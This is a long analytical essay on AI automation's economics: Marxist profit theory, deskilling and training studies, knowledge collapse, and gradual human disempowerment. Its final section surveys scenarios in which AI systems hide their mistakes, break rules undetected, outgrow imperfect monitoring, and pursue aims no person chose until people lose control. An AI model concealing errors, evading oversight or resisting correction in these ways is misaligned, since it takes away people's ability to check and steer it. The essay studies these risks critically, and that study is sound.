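Morris-Suzuki (1984), in *Robots and Capitalism*, tried to reconcile automated factories with Marx's theory. She argued that manufacturing could be fully automated only if people went on producing surplus value by writing software. She conceded that this was temporary, because firms could automate software writing too. AI coding tools have made that concession much more important. Steedman (1985), in a reply with the same title, concluded that a fully automated economy could have private owners, no surplus value and a positive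 rate of profit. In his view, full automation exposes a limit of the labour theory of value, not of capitalism.

The Marxist economist Michael Roberts (2018) disagrees, arguing that Dmitriev's robot economy would not be capitalist because machines create no value unless people set them going, and individual capitalists would make no profit. He assumes the theory that Dmitriev's example challenges. If capitalism is defined as a system of wage labour, the robot economy would not qualify, but its owners would still have 20 more machines than they needed. Roberts also argues that falling profits would cause worsening crises long before full automation. Economies at that stage would still have workers, so Okishio's objection applies to this claim.

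### Marxists on AI

In *Why Machines Cannot Create Value* (1997), the philosopher George Caffentzis argues that even intelligent machines cannot create value. His reason is that labour creates value partly because workers can refuse to work. Employers have to bargain with workers but not with machines, which helps to explain how income is divided between wages and profit. But it is hard to see why a product would stop earning a profit because the machine that made it could not go on strike.

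Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff take a less traditional view in *Inhuman Power* (2019), which Liu cites for the possibility that artificial general intelligence could make people completely redundant. They consider whether such an AI might count as labour and create value itself. If it did, Dmitriev's extra 20 machines would be surplus value. Marx's account of profit would still hold, but replacing people would no longer reduce profit.

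An article from Counterfire, a British socialist organisation, maintains the older view that capitalism cannot replace human labour with AI "and emerge unscathed". It argues that automated firms may still look very profitable because they capture a larger share of the surplus that workers produce across the economy. On this account, high profits at AI companies are not evidence against Marx. Only the average rate of profit across the economy could be, and that rate depends on many things besides automation.

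Other Marxists focus more on what happens to workers. Liu uses Marx's reasoning to argue that very high unemployment is unlikely under capitalism, because displaced workers become cheap to hire, which gives firms less reason to buy costly robots. Low wages do much less to discourage automation when firms can use software that gets cheaper each year.

In *Secular Immiseration*, Moraitis uses Marx to explain why work is becoming less secure even without mass unemployment. He argues that rising productivity pushes people out of their jobs and also makes the economy less dynamic, so fewer new jobs open up for them. The result is a growing surplus population of people whom employers need only from time to time, and who do casual work or live in the slums around large cities.

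Aaron Benanav blames job losses on slow growth rather than faster automation. As Moraitis describes his case, world manufacturing has had too much capacity since the 1970s, which weakened profits and output growth and pushed displaced workers into badly paid services. If output per worker rises by 2 per cent a year and output by 3 per cent, employment grows by about 1 per cent. If output growth slows to 1 per cent, employment shrinks by about 1 per cent, although automation is no faster than before. Benanav made this case before language models could do much office work, so it does not rule out a larger role for automation now. Moraitis accepts much of Benanav's case but thinks rising productivity itself causes the stagnation. Unlike Benanav's arithmetic, that claim depends on Marx's theory of value.

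### If labour is not the only source of profit

Dmitriev's example is a good reason to reject the labour theory of value, as most economists do. Marx's account of competition doesn't depend on that theory, because firms have to copy a rival's cheaper method whatever the source of profit.

The claim that the rate of profit must fall does depend on the labour theory of value. Profit rates could still fall if land and energy became scarce or if companies built far too many data centres, but replacing workers does not by itself cause either. Large pay rises could also lower profit rates, as in the grain economy, but they become less likely as AI does more of the work, because workers competing with cheap machines have little bargaining power. If real wages stay flat or fall while firms keep cutting costs, the rate of profit should rise on Okishio's assumptions. Owners would then see no fall in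 returns that might make them stop automating, even if automation were doing serious damage elsewhere.

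## What is lost when firms hand over thinking and training

A firm can earn good profits for years while the skills it relies on decline, because the people who already have those skills are still at work. Workers who leave a task to a machine get less practice, so they may forget the skill or never learn it. When a machine does the junior work, the firm also loses the income that used to pay for training, and it may prefer to hire people its rivals have trained. People who stop solving problems themselves also stop adding to the knowledge others can learn from.

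### Skills that fade or never form

*The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the work that builds expertise "productive struggle". People have to explain things, correct their errors and reason under uncertainty. If AI does this work, a beginner can produce good results without learning how.

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots during the examination. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using such software routinely. It compared the examinations they did without AI before and after the software was introduced. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors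 found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a change of season could also explain the fall. The review found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

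A later, larger trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
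| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. Some of that gain remained afterwards, but it almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The software therefore seems to have neither taught nor harmed these doctors, although three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a final rate between about 23 and 31 per cent. That range allows for a modest loss of skill, but not quite one as large as in Poland.

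Both results could be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while AI was part of their routine, whereas the Norwegian doctors had gone back to practising without it. AI had also not improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have depended on it. Neither study can show what happens to a doctor who works with AI for ten years.

The best evidence on skills that never form is a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises. Fifty-two software developers learned to use a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant scored 17 per cent lower on a test without it, and they did not finish the work significantly faster. People who delegated the work to the assistant scored lowest. Because the trial assigned the assistant at random, it is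 better evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it covers few people, one library and a short time.

AI can also help beginners. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) lists seven studies, in work from programming to taxi driving, in which less skilled people gained most from AI. In a study of 5,179 customer-support agents, novices became 34 per cent more productive. *AI and the Future of Talent* (Garicano, 2025) attributes this to the software passing on the best agents' methods. But these studies mainly measure what people achieve while using AI, and Shen and Tamkin's result is a reason not to assume that they could do as well without it.

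### How junior work pays for training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to teach skills that any employer can use, because a rival can hire the worker once trained. Luis Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The AI Becker problem* explains how professional firms avoided this problem. A law firm could bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, so her work paid for her training before she was ready to leave.

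Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when this bargain survives AI. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that the trainee in their model has no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so she works in exchange for it. The firm spreads the training out because she has no reason to stay once she has learned everything.

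A simplified version with invented figures shows the firm's decision. A fully trained lawyer can bill £200,000 a year at any firm, so rivals will offer her close to that, and her employer can profit from her only during training. (All amounts are on top of a basic wage, which is all she receives until she finishes.) She discounts future income at 20 per cent a year and stays only if finishing is worth at least as much to her as leaving now. If she has *t* years left, the firm can therefore have taught her no more than she needs to bill

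£200,000 × e^(−0.2*t*),

where e is about 2.718. Her billings rise at the same rate as she discounts them, so each year of training is worth the same to the firm in today's money. If training lasts *T* years, the firm's total profit in today's money is *T* × £200,000 × e^(−0.2*T*). This is highest when *T* is five years, with the trainee starting at £200,000/e, or about £74,000 a year.

AI interferes if it can do the work she would have started with. The table's first column gives the billings of the least skilled lawyer whom clients will still pay for instead of using AI.

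| Least skilled lawyer clients will pay for | Fully trained lawyer | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's profit from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | £200,000 | 4 | 5 years | £368,000 |
| £100,000 | £200,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | £347,000 |
| £160,000 | £200,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | £179,000 |
| £160,000 | £500,000 | 3.1 | 5 years | £920,000 |

If recruiting a trainee and teaching her enough to start costs £250,000, the firm stops training only in the third case. In the fourth, AI does just as much of the junior work but also makes trained lawyers far more productive, so training is more profitable than ever.

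Garicano and Rayo call the ratio in the table the expertise leverage ratio. Their main result is that training is at least as profitable as before AI whenever the ratio is above e. In the example, this is because the trainee would have started above AI's level anyway. Below e, training gets shorter and may stop. The rule is hard to apply in practice, partly because an earlier version of the paper defined the ratio differently, comparing the trained person with AI working alone.

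Training can stop even when it is well worth doing. In the third case the firm is £71,000 short, while the trainee would gain a career worth about £800,000 to her today. She would gladly borrow the money to cover the shortfall, but a bank is reluctant to lend it because it cannot repossess what she has learned.

A shortage of trained lawyers would partly correct the problem by raising what they can charge. If their billings rose from £200,000 to £250,000, the profit in the third case would double to about £357,000 and the firm would start training again. But this works only if AI has not also learned to do the experts' work, and even then clients would have to manage with too few experts while new ones trained.

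### What firms leave out when they automate junior work

In Garicano and Rayo's model, the decision affects only the firm and the trainee. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect on everyone else. In this model, people learn by doing tasks and later become managers, who use their skill together with AI to create new tasks for juniors. Since the skills are useful throughout an industry, a firm that automates junior tasks also reduces the supply of skilled managers for other firms. The firm has no reason to consider that loss, and no single trainee can accept a pay cut large enough to change its decision.

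If people learn a great deal from their work, the same economy can settle into one of two states. In the better one, juniors do many tasks, learn quickly and become managers who create more junior work. In the worse one, firms automate most or all junior tasks, and few people become skilled. Cheaper AI improves the better state because managers use it to create tasks, but it worsens the other because firms use it to automate the remaining junior work.

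In the worse state, workers are worse off and the economy produces less. But firms' profits are roughly the same in both states, because the extra savings from automation make up for the smaller number of new tasks. Unlike the firms in the Layoff Trap, these firms do not damage their own profits, so they could not tell from their profits that anything was wrong. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating tasks and subsidise spending on new ones at the same rate. They warn that a tax on all uses of AI could backfire by making new tasks more expensive to create. Their results come from theory and numerical examples, and nobody has shown that real industries have two such states.

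Knowledge could be lost even if every beginner still had a job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that people cannot fully write down and instead learn by working beside someone who has it. In the model, each beginner works for one expert and becomes exactly as good as that expert. Beginners compete to work for the best experts, but they cannot pay an expert to take them on because they have no savings and wages cannot fall below zero.

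If there are as many beginners as experts and an expert needs four beginners to run a business, only the best quarter of experts can run one, and they train everybody. If machines take over half of the beginners' tasks, each business needs only two beginners, so the best half of experts can run one. Output rises immediately, because machines do the automated tasks better and more experts are producing. But half of the beginners now learn from experts who weren't good enough to run a business before. A Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe a population with a few exceptional people. If ability follows one with an exponent of four, skill rises by 19 per cent per generation with automation, instead of 41 per cent without it.

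The effect can reverse if AI saves experts so much time that the best of them take on more beginners than before. There is no direct evidence yet that AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors, only press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms. The evidence that mentors matter is stronger. Ide cites a study of a large company whose younger engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. The employment figures in the third section would not show this kind of damage, because they count junior jobs but don't record who supervises the people in them.

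### What happens to shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to what a whole community knows. In one of its examples, a software engineer tracks down a rare fault to repair her own system. If she posts an explanation on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, many others can use it. She would have no explanation to post if AI had repaired the fault for her.

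In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge. People's effort produces both kinds at once, but they consider only the benefit to their own decision. AI supplies knowledge of the case, so people make less effort and contribute less general knowledge. Old knowledge also becomes less useful as the world changes.

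The stock of general knowledge, *X*, therefore changes from one period to the next according to

next *X* = 1 ÷ (*d* + 1 ÷ (*X* + *n*)),

where *n* is what people add and *d* is how much the world changes. If *d* is 0.1 and people add 5 each period, a stock of 5 stays at 5. If AI led them to add only 2.5 each period from then on, the stock would settle at about 3.9. A collapse requires a further effect. General knowledge makes effort more rewarding, so a smaller stock leads people to make still less effort, which shrinks the stock again.

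This spiral can reduce the stock to zero only if effort responds very strongly to its reward. The model sets the cost of effort *q* at *q*^α/α, and complete collapse requires α below 1.25. Below that value, a 1 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by more than 4 per cent when knowledge is already scarce. If effort is that responsive and AI is accurate enough, general knowledge falls to zero however much there was at the start. If effort is less responsive, better AI still reduces the stock but cannot eliminate it.

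*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds. It also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI has helped design new proteins, and in a version of their model where AI generates some knowledge, the stock of knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, complains that the model has no overlapping generations, so no older people can pass on what they know. These objections make complete collapse look unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a gradual decline in fields where people mostly learn from one another's published answers.

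There are signs of the first step. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, and Acemoglu and colleagues think the evidence strongly indicates that programmers are asking AI instead. They report a similar pattern on Wikipedia for subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But fewer posts doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge, since some of the missing posts might only have repeated old answers.

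In the model, people can be better off in the long run if AI is less accurate. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a two-stage policy of temporarily banning AI agents while knowledge recovers, then permanently capping their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this politically infeasible. It would also cause harm in the meantime, since a doctor with a deliberately vague assistant would make avoidable mistakes.

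A better option is to find more effective ways to pool the knowledge that people still produce, because in the model this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. How AI pools this knowledge also matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, but that replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

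### Keeping people trained

Losing a skill often does no harm. Hardly anyone still needs to know how to use a library's card catalogue, and earlier warnings about what technology would do to people's minds have mostly proved wrong. But this history is most reassuring about skills that a machine has replaced completely and reliably. It is less reassuring about drafting contracts, because a lawyer who checks contracts written by AI still needs much of what she would have learned by drafting them.

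Firms and governments can also pay for training directly. In the law-firm example, a subsidy of £71,000 per trainee would be enough. Silicon Continent cites Singapore, which refunds firms up to 90 per cent of wage costs when they provide certified training, and suggests that competitors could share the cost of training through an industry body. Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could agree to lower pay for some years after training, or that universities could bring students to a higher level before they start work. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes publicly supported placements, and predicts that young people will pay for extra degrees and courses themselves if nobody else does.

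How people use AI matters as well as how much they use it. A firm could have trainees attempt a task before they see the machine's answer, or have them explain why the answer is right. Either would take longer, and some of the benefit would go to whichever firm employed them later. Garicano thinks firms currently favour automation over tools that help their staff, because cutting jobs saves money sooner.

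### When people have to check the machine or take over

A weakened skill does little harm while the machine works well. Suppose AI raises a hospital's detection rate by four percentage points when it is running, but doctors who have grown used to it score six points below the original rate when they work without it. Patients still gain overall as long as the software runs more than 60 per cent of the time. If it breaks down for one day a year, the hospital has little reason to worry about its doctors' unaided skill.

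The calculation changes if many hospitals use the same software and it fails everywhere at once, or if a fault goes unnoticed for months. It also changes if the doctor is there to catch the software's mistakes, because then the skill is needed while the software is running, and a doctor who sees only what the software marks can't catch what it misses.

Silicon Continent calls the level of skill a person needs to oversee AI the supervision threshold. People above it can recognise a subtle security flaw in AI-written code or a plausible but false statement in a report. As AI improves, its remaining mistakes may get harder to spot, which would raise the threshold just as beginners lose the work that would have helped them reach it. Garicano thinks there could be a shortage of people who can direct, evaluate and overrule powerful AI systems. The software company in the second section, where reviewers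 could not keep up with the extra code, may be an early case, although the reviewers were short of time, not necessarily skill.

A firm that loses its ability to check or replace its AI would suffer much of the harm itself, so it has a reason to keep some people in practice. But it may not notice the loss until something goes wrong, and training new experts would then take years. In the meantime, it could hire experienced people from its rivals if some of those rivals had kept training their staff.

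## Whether competition could remove people from control

A hospital or software company that can no longer check its AI can still switch it off, though doing so might severely disrupt its work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition could take away even that choice. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace them there, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think this could end in human extinction even if no AI system ever plots against anyone.

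### From efficiency to catastrophe in six steps

Combining the work of several writers gives an argument with six steps, each of which makes the next more likely.

1. Technical: machines become cheaper, faster and better than people at making decisions as well as at doing the work.
2. Economic: firms that wait for a person's approval lose business to firms that don't, so people drop out of the decisions.
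3. Economic: automated firms trade more and more with one another, and human workers and customers become a small part of their business.
4. Political: governments get most of their revenue from those firms and use machines as officials, police and soldiers, so they need their citizens less.
5. Political: firms and governments stop serving people, who can no longer change this by striking, shopping elsewhere, voting or rebelling.
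6. Economic: land, energy and water go to uses that pay better than keeping people alive.

The owners of the machines would lose control too only if the machines ended up pursuing aims that no person chose and nobody could correct. Much of the disagreement is about whether competition alone would cause this.

There is already some evidence for the second step. At the software company in the second section, people reviewed a falling share of the code as AI wrote more of it. But competition puts more pressure on some decisions than on others. If suppliers' offers stay open for ten minutes and a manager takes an hour to approve a purchase, a firm that waits for the manager misses every offer. An extra hour makes no difference to a decision that takes months, such as where to build a factory. Firms could therefore keep people in charge of large, slow decisions with little competitive disadvantage,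 provided those people understand what they are approving.

### Companies that trade with one another

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, imagines how the third step might end. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers include parents who drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time for good commercial reasons. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the company makes batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. An economy of such companies could keep building mines, railways and factories, and show excellent growth, without benefiting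 anyone.

In Alexander's simplest case, one company makes mining robots from steel and takes payment in steel, while another uses mining robots to produce steel and takes payment in robots. The two could keep supplying each other forever, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander also explains why this might not happen. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of trade should lead back to a human customer. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop, so one could arise only by accident. But he worries that long chains may drift away from what the human customer wants. If a hundred companies stood between a mine and the final customer, and each passed on 99 per cent of what its own customer wanted, only 37 per cent of what the final customer wanted would reach the mine. Alexander did not expect this future, because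 he thought a superintelligent AI would probably improve explosively while still in the laboratory and transform the world before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a fuller scenario, which it calls a production web. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, close deals faster with one another than with anybody else. Within a few years they have replaced almost all their staff, who receive generous pay-offs. They switch from banks to digital currencies, which are faster but leave regulators with no records to audit. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the companies are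 not serving them, everyone depends on the factories, which are well defended. The companies then gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate and keep up. In the second retelling, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one company would achieve little while the others still faced competitive pressure, so he wants rules that reduce the pressure itself.

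Besides competition, Critch's story depends on software that doesn't reliably do what the directors want. In the story, each company's real objective is a mass of numbers that its developers tuned for productive business and that nobody can read. If the software reliably did what the directors wanted, they could tell it to leave the farmland alone.

Kulveit and colleagues quote a later estimate by Critch of an additional 50 per cent chance that people gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. This is a personal judgement, and modest disagreements about each step lead to very different overall probabilities. If each of the six steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the overall probability is 53 per cent, but it falls to 12 per cent if each step has a 70 per cent chance.

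### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a reason machines' aims might drift even if nobody wants them to. Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others, so it does not require genes. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different purposes, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy whatever works.

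Hendrycks expects this process to favour what he calls selfish systems, which spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend anything. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it does better whenever it can break the law undetected. Suppose each kind of company starts with half the market, and the law-abiding ones grow by 10 per cent a year while the others grow by 12 per cent. After fifty years, the others have 71 per cent of the market, although no company set out to make the economy less honest. Hendrycks thinks AI could change much faster, because developers, or the AI systems themselves, could produce new versions within minutes.

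Whether selection harms people depends on who does the selecting. Hendrycks describes how web browsers evolved from simple programs into Chrome, which displaced Internet Explorer because Explorer was slow, unreliable and insecure. Browsers got better for users because users chose between them. But Hendrycks argues that a product can also spread because it only appears useful, and that AI systems may become good at appearing useful. Selection by customers should therefore work well against visible faults, such as slowness, but badly against hidden ones, such as a system concealing its mistakes.

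### Whether market prices would stop drifting machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether prices would keep such systems under control. In their model, a machine uses electricity to make copies of itself and goods for people, and its software sets the split between the two. Each copy has the same software. A sound machine makes exactly one copy, which replaces it when it wears out, and then makes goods. A drifting machine makes slightly more than one copy.

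The danger comes from the limited supply of electricity. In an invented example, *H* machines sharing 100 units of electricity have a total output of 400*H* ÷ (*H* + 100).

| Machines | Total output | Output needed to replace the machines | Goods left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. If drifting machines spread until there are 300, the economy produces 50% more than before, but all of its output is machines.

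If buyers understand each machine's software perfectly, prices can stop this drift. Buyers pay nothing for a drifting machine, so the firm that owns it can't profit from its extra copies and gives it too little electricity to multiply. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself per generation gets as much electricity as any other and multiplies tenfold in about 24 generations.

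Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the intermediate case, where buyers see roughly how many copies a machine has made. Unless this information is perfect, the only stable outcome is the one in which people get nothing, however accurate the information is. Suppose buyers' readings of the number of copies are wrong by up to 0.1 either way, with large errors rarer than small ones. Sound machines then have readings between 0.9 and 1.1, and buyers scrap the copies of any machine with a reading above 1.1.

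- A machine that makes 1.05 copies reads too high 12.5 per cent of the time. On average 0.92 of its copies survive, so it dies out.
- A machine that makes 1.01 copies reads too high only 0.5 per cent of the time. On average 1.005 copies survive, so it spreads. After 1,000 generations there are about 140 times as many.

Better monitoring slows the spread. If the error were at most 0.01, a machine making 1.0001 copies could still get through, but it would take about 14,000 generations to double. A generation in this model means building a new machine, not copying a file, so people would have a long time to notice. The result also depends on the pattern of errors. Ely and Szentes assume that the chance of an error falls smoothly to zero as errors approach the maximum. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the measurement for the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be too high 5 per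 cent of the time, and the machine would die out.

The model also assumes that people cannot change the software and that machines install their own code on their copies. A firm that reinstalled a tested original on every new machine would stop small changes from accumulating. That protection would weaken if AI systems designed their own successors, because there would be no fixed original to reinstall.

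In the model, ownership is not enough to protect people. They own all the firms and all the electricity, and they can switch off any machine. Yet in the stable outcome, their electricity is worth nothing and they have nothing to consume.

### How the economy, the state and culture could change together

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two reasons why large institutions mostly serve people. One is that people deliberately press them to, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. The other is that institutions cannot function without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work. Nobody has to plan this or care about her. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much we rely on the need for human work because we have never lived without it.

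Kulveit and colleagues expect several economic pressures to combine. Firms that hand authority to AI decide faster. Investors prefer businesses that can copy a trained system to those that must train staff for years. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Families and firms invest less in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. People could become richer through shares or benefits while losing influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would begin if people could no longer afford land, energy or food because automated firms outbid them.

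States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped persuade governments to build schools and extend political rights, and that even dictators need police who are willing to obey them. AI could provide the revenue, the officials and the police instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil money, whose governments need little from their citizens and often listen to them less. This tendency has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, although its government still depends on people to work, pay taxes and staff its army.

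Culture has also had a crude safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers runs out of people to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Developers trained later models on text that included press reports and posts about Sydney, and other companies' models can now imitate it easily. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly through machines.

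The most original part of the argument is that these changes reinforce one another. Automated firms could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, so the state might not restrain them. Fixing one problem can also create another. If governments tax AI profits and pay everyone a basic income, people can buy what they need, but they become dependent on a state that no longer relies on them. This is a serious difficulty for the policies in earlier sections that rely on transfers, but not a reason to reject them, since people without an income would have even less influence.

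Kulveit and colleagues present no model or data for estimating how likely this is or how fast it would happen. They suggest tracking, among other things, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation becomes. They also propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning property, and taxes on income from AI. They regard most of these as temporary measures that would require international agreement, because countries that adopted them alone could fall behind. They think nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

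### Human owners, human customers and the law

One objection is that people will still own shares, land and bank accounts. Alexander raises this himself, reasoning that someone had to invest in the first company, so the profits should eventually go to human shareholders however many companies own one another. A commenter on his essay adds that even if most people lost their economic role, a few million extremely rich owners would still decide what to buy.

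But people can own a firm without deciding what it does. A shareholder who puts her savings in an automated fund, which appoints automated managers, chooses only the fund. She will do this willingly if the fund earns more than she could, and each owner who delegates makes it harder for the others to earn a good return without delegating too. She still receives the profits, and she can withdraw her money as long as somebody enforces her claim.

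Property rights are only as strong as the institutions that enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who suggested in 2018 that AI might multiply until people could not afford necessities and were too weak to defend their property. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that ownership does not preserve power in times of rapid growth, and gave the example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost influence to industrialists during the industrial revolution. That example is good evidence for relative disempowerment but poor evidence for the sixth step, because the country went on enforcing the aristocrats' property rights as they grew weaker.

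Automated firms might also want to keep property law, since they would need contracts with one another. Alexander mentions this as perhaps the most hopeful possibility. But their laws might not protect people, because a legal system can protect the property of some groups and not others.

### If the machines do what their owners want

Obedient machines would be a much stronger safeguard than property law. In the production web scenario, company directors and governments discover the danger too late. If their AI systems were capable and honest, the systems could warn them years earlier and would stop when told to. A handful of governments hold most of the world's economic and military power. They regulate companies for reasons much less serious than their own survival, and there are few enough of them to negotiate with one another.

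Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedient systems are not enough, because each could do what its owner asked while competition pushed all the owners in a direction none of them wanted. The owners would be in the same position as the two supermarkets in the first section, except that they would have a far stronger incentive to reach an agreement. Each supermarket ignored the sales its rival would lose, but no government can ignore its own extinction. However, gradual disempowerment is more like climate change, where harm builds up slowly, than nuclear war, where the disaster would be sudden and obvious. Governments have so far avoided nuclear war but have done much worse on climate change.

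The strength of the competitive pressure would depend on how much owners lose by keeping people safe and in charge. Supporting people may cost very little in a fast-growing economy. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their returns, while one small group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. When the other owners' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the group's has grown about 6,900-fold, so its share of the total has fallen by less than a third. But if waiting for human approval made the group grow at half the others' rate, its wealth would grow only 100-fold in that time, and its share would fall by 99 per cent.

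Competition is therefore a weak reason to expect that people will go unfed, but a much stronger reason to expect that they will stop making the decisions. A law requiring every firm to get human approval for its decisions would remove the disadvantage of keeping people in charge, provided firms in countries without such a law could not take over the business.

### Machines that need people to repair them

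Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, argued in 2023 that fears of extinction overlook the physical world. ChatGPT would last a few seconds at best, he wrote, if people stopped maintaining and powering the computers that run it. Through billions of years of trial and error, living things evolved to find their own energy, repair themselves and reproduce. No robot can do all three. Fix thinks people would have to let artificial cells evolve for a very long time to get machines that could.

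Machines that destroyed the people who maintain them would soon stop working, which is a good argument against an early catastrophe. Companies cannot yet sell a household robot that does every chore without a person steering it, so an industrial system that mines, builds and repairs without people is some way off.

The argument is less convincing about the long run. An automated economy could sustain itself if its factories, mines and repair robots maintained one another, just as people now maintain machines that could never have evolved. Each robot would not have to repair and reproduce itself like an animal. Firms also have a commercial reason to automate maintenance, as with any other costly work. Fix's prediction that only evolution could produce a self-sustaining system is therefore more speculative than his description of today's machines.

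Physical dependence also gives power only to the people the machines depend on. If a million well-paid technicians could keep the system running, the other eight billion people would have no power of this kind. The technicians could strike, but each would lose a good income, and their employers would have a strong incentive to train other people or build machines to replace them.

Fix adds that mass unemployment would stop automation anyway, because if firms paid nobody, they would have no revenue. But owners who spend and invest enough can replace workers as a source of sales (see the sixth section), so mass unemployment would not reliably stop automation.

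### Control by a few owners or by no one

Most people could lose their influence in two very different ways, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

| | A few owners keep control | Nobody keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| What the machines do | Obey their owners | Pursue aims that no person chose |
| What everyone else lives on | Whatever the owners or the state they control will give | Whatever the automated economy leaves |
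| What would help most | Spreading ownership and political power early | Keeping AI systems understandable and easy to correct |

If a few owners keep control, the first five steps can all happen without any technical failure. Perfectly obedient machines would make this outcome easier, because a ruler with an automated army has no soldiers who might refuse to fire. The danger to other people's lives would then depend on the owners' intentions. Feeding everyone would cost them a tiny part of their income, so mass death would require cruelty, war or extraordinary neglect.

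If nobody keeps control, the owners lose too, though their companies might keep growing. This is the only scenario in which the pursuit of profit destroys the people it was meant to enrich. Alexander imagines a company that is told to maximise shareholder value and does so even if its shareholders die, because nobody told it to keep them alive.

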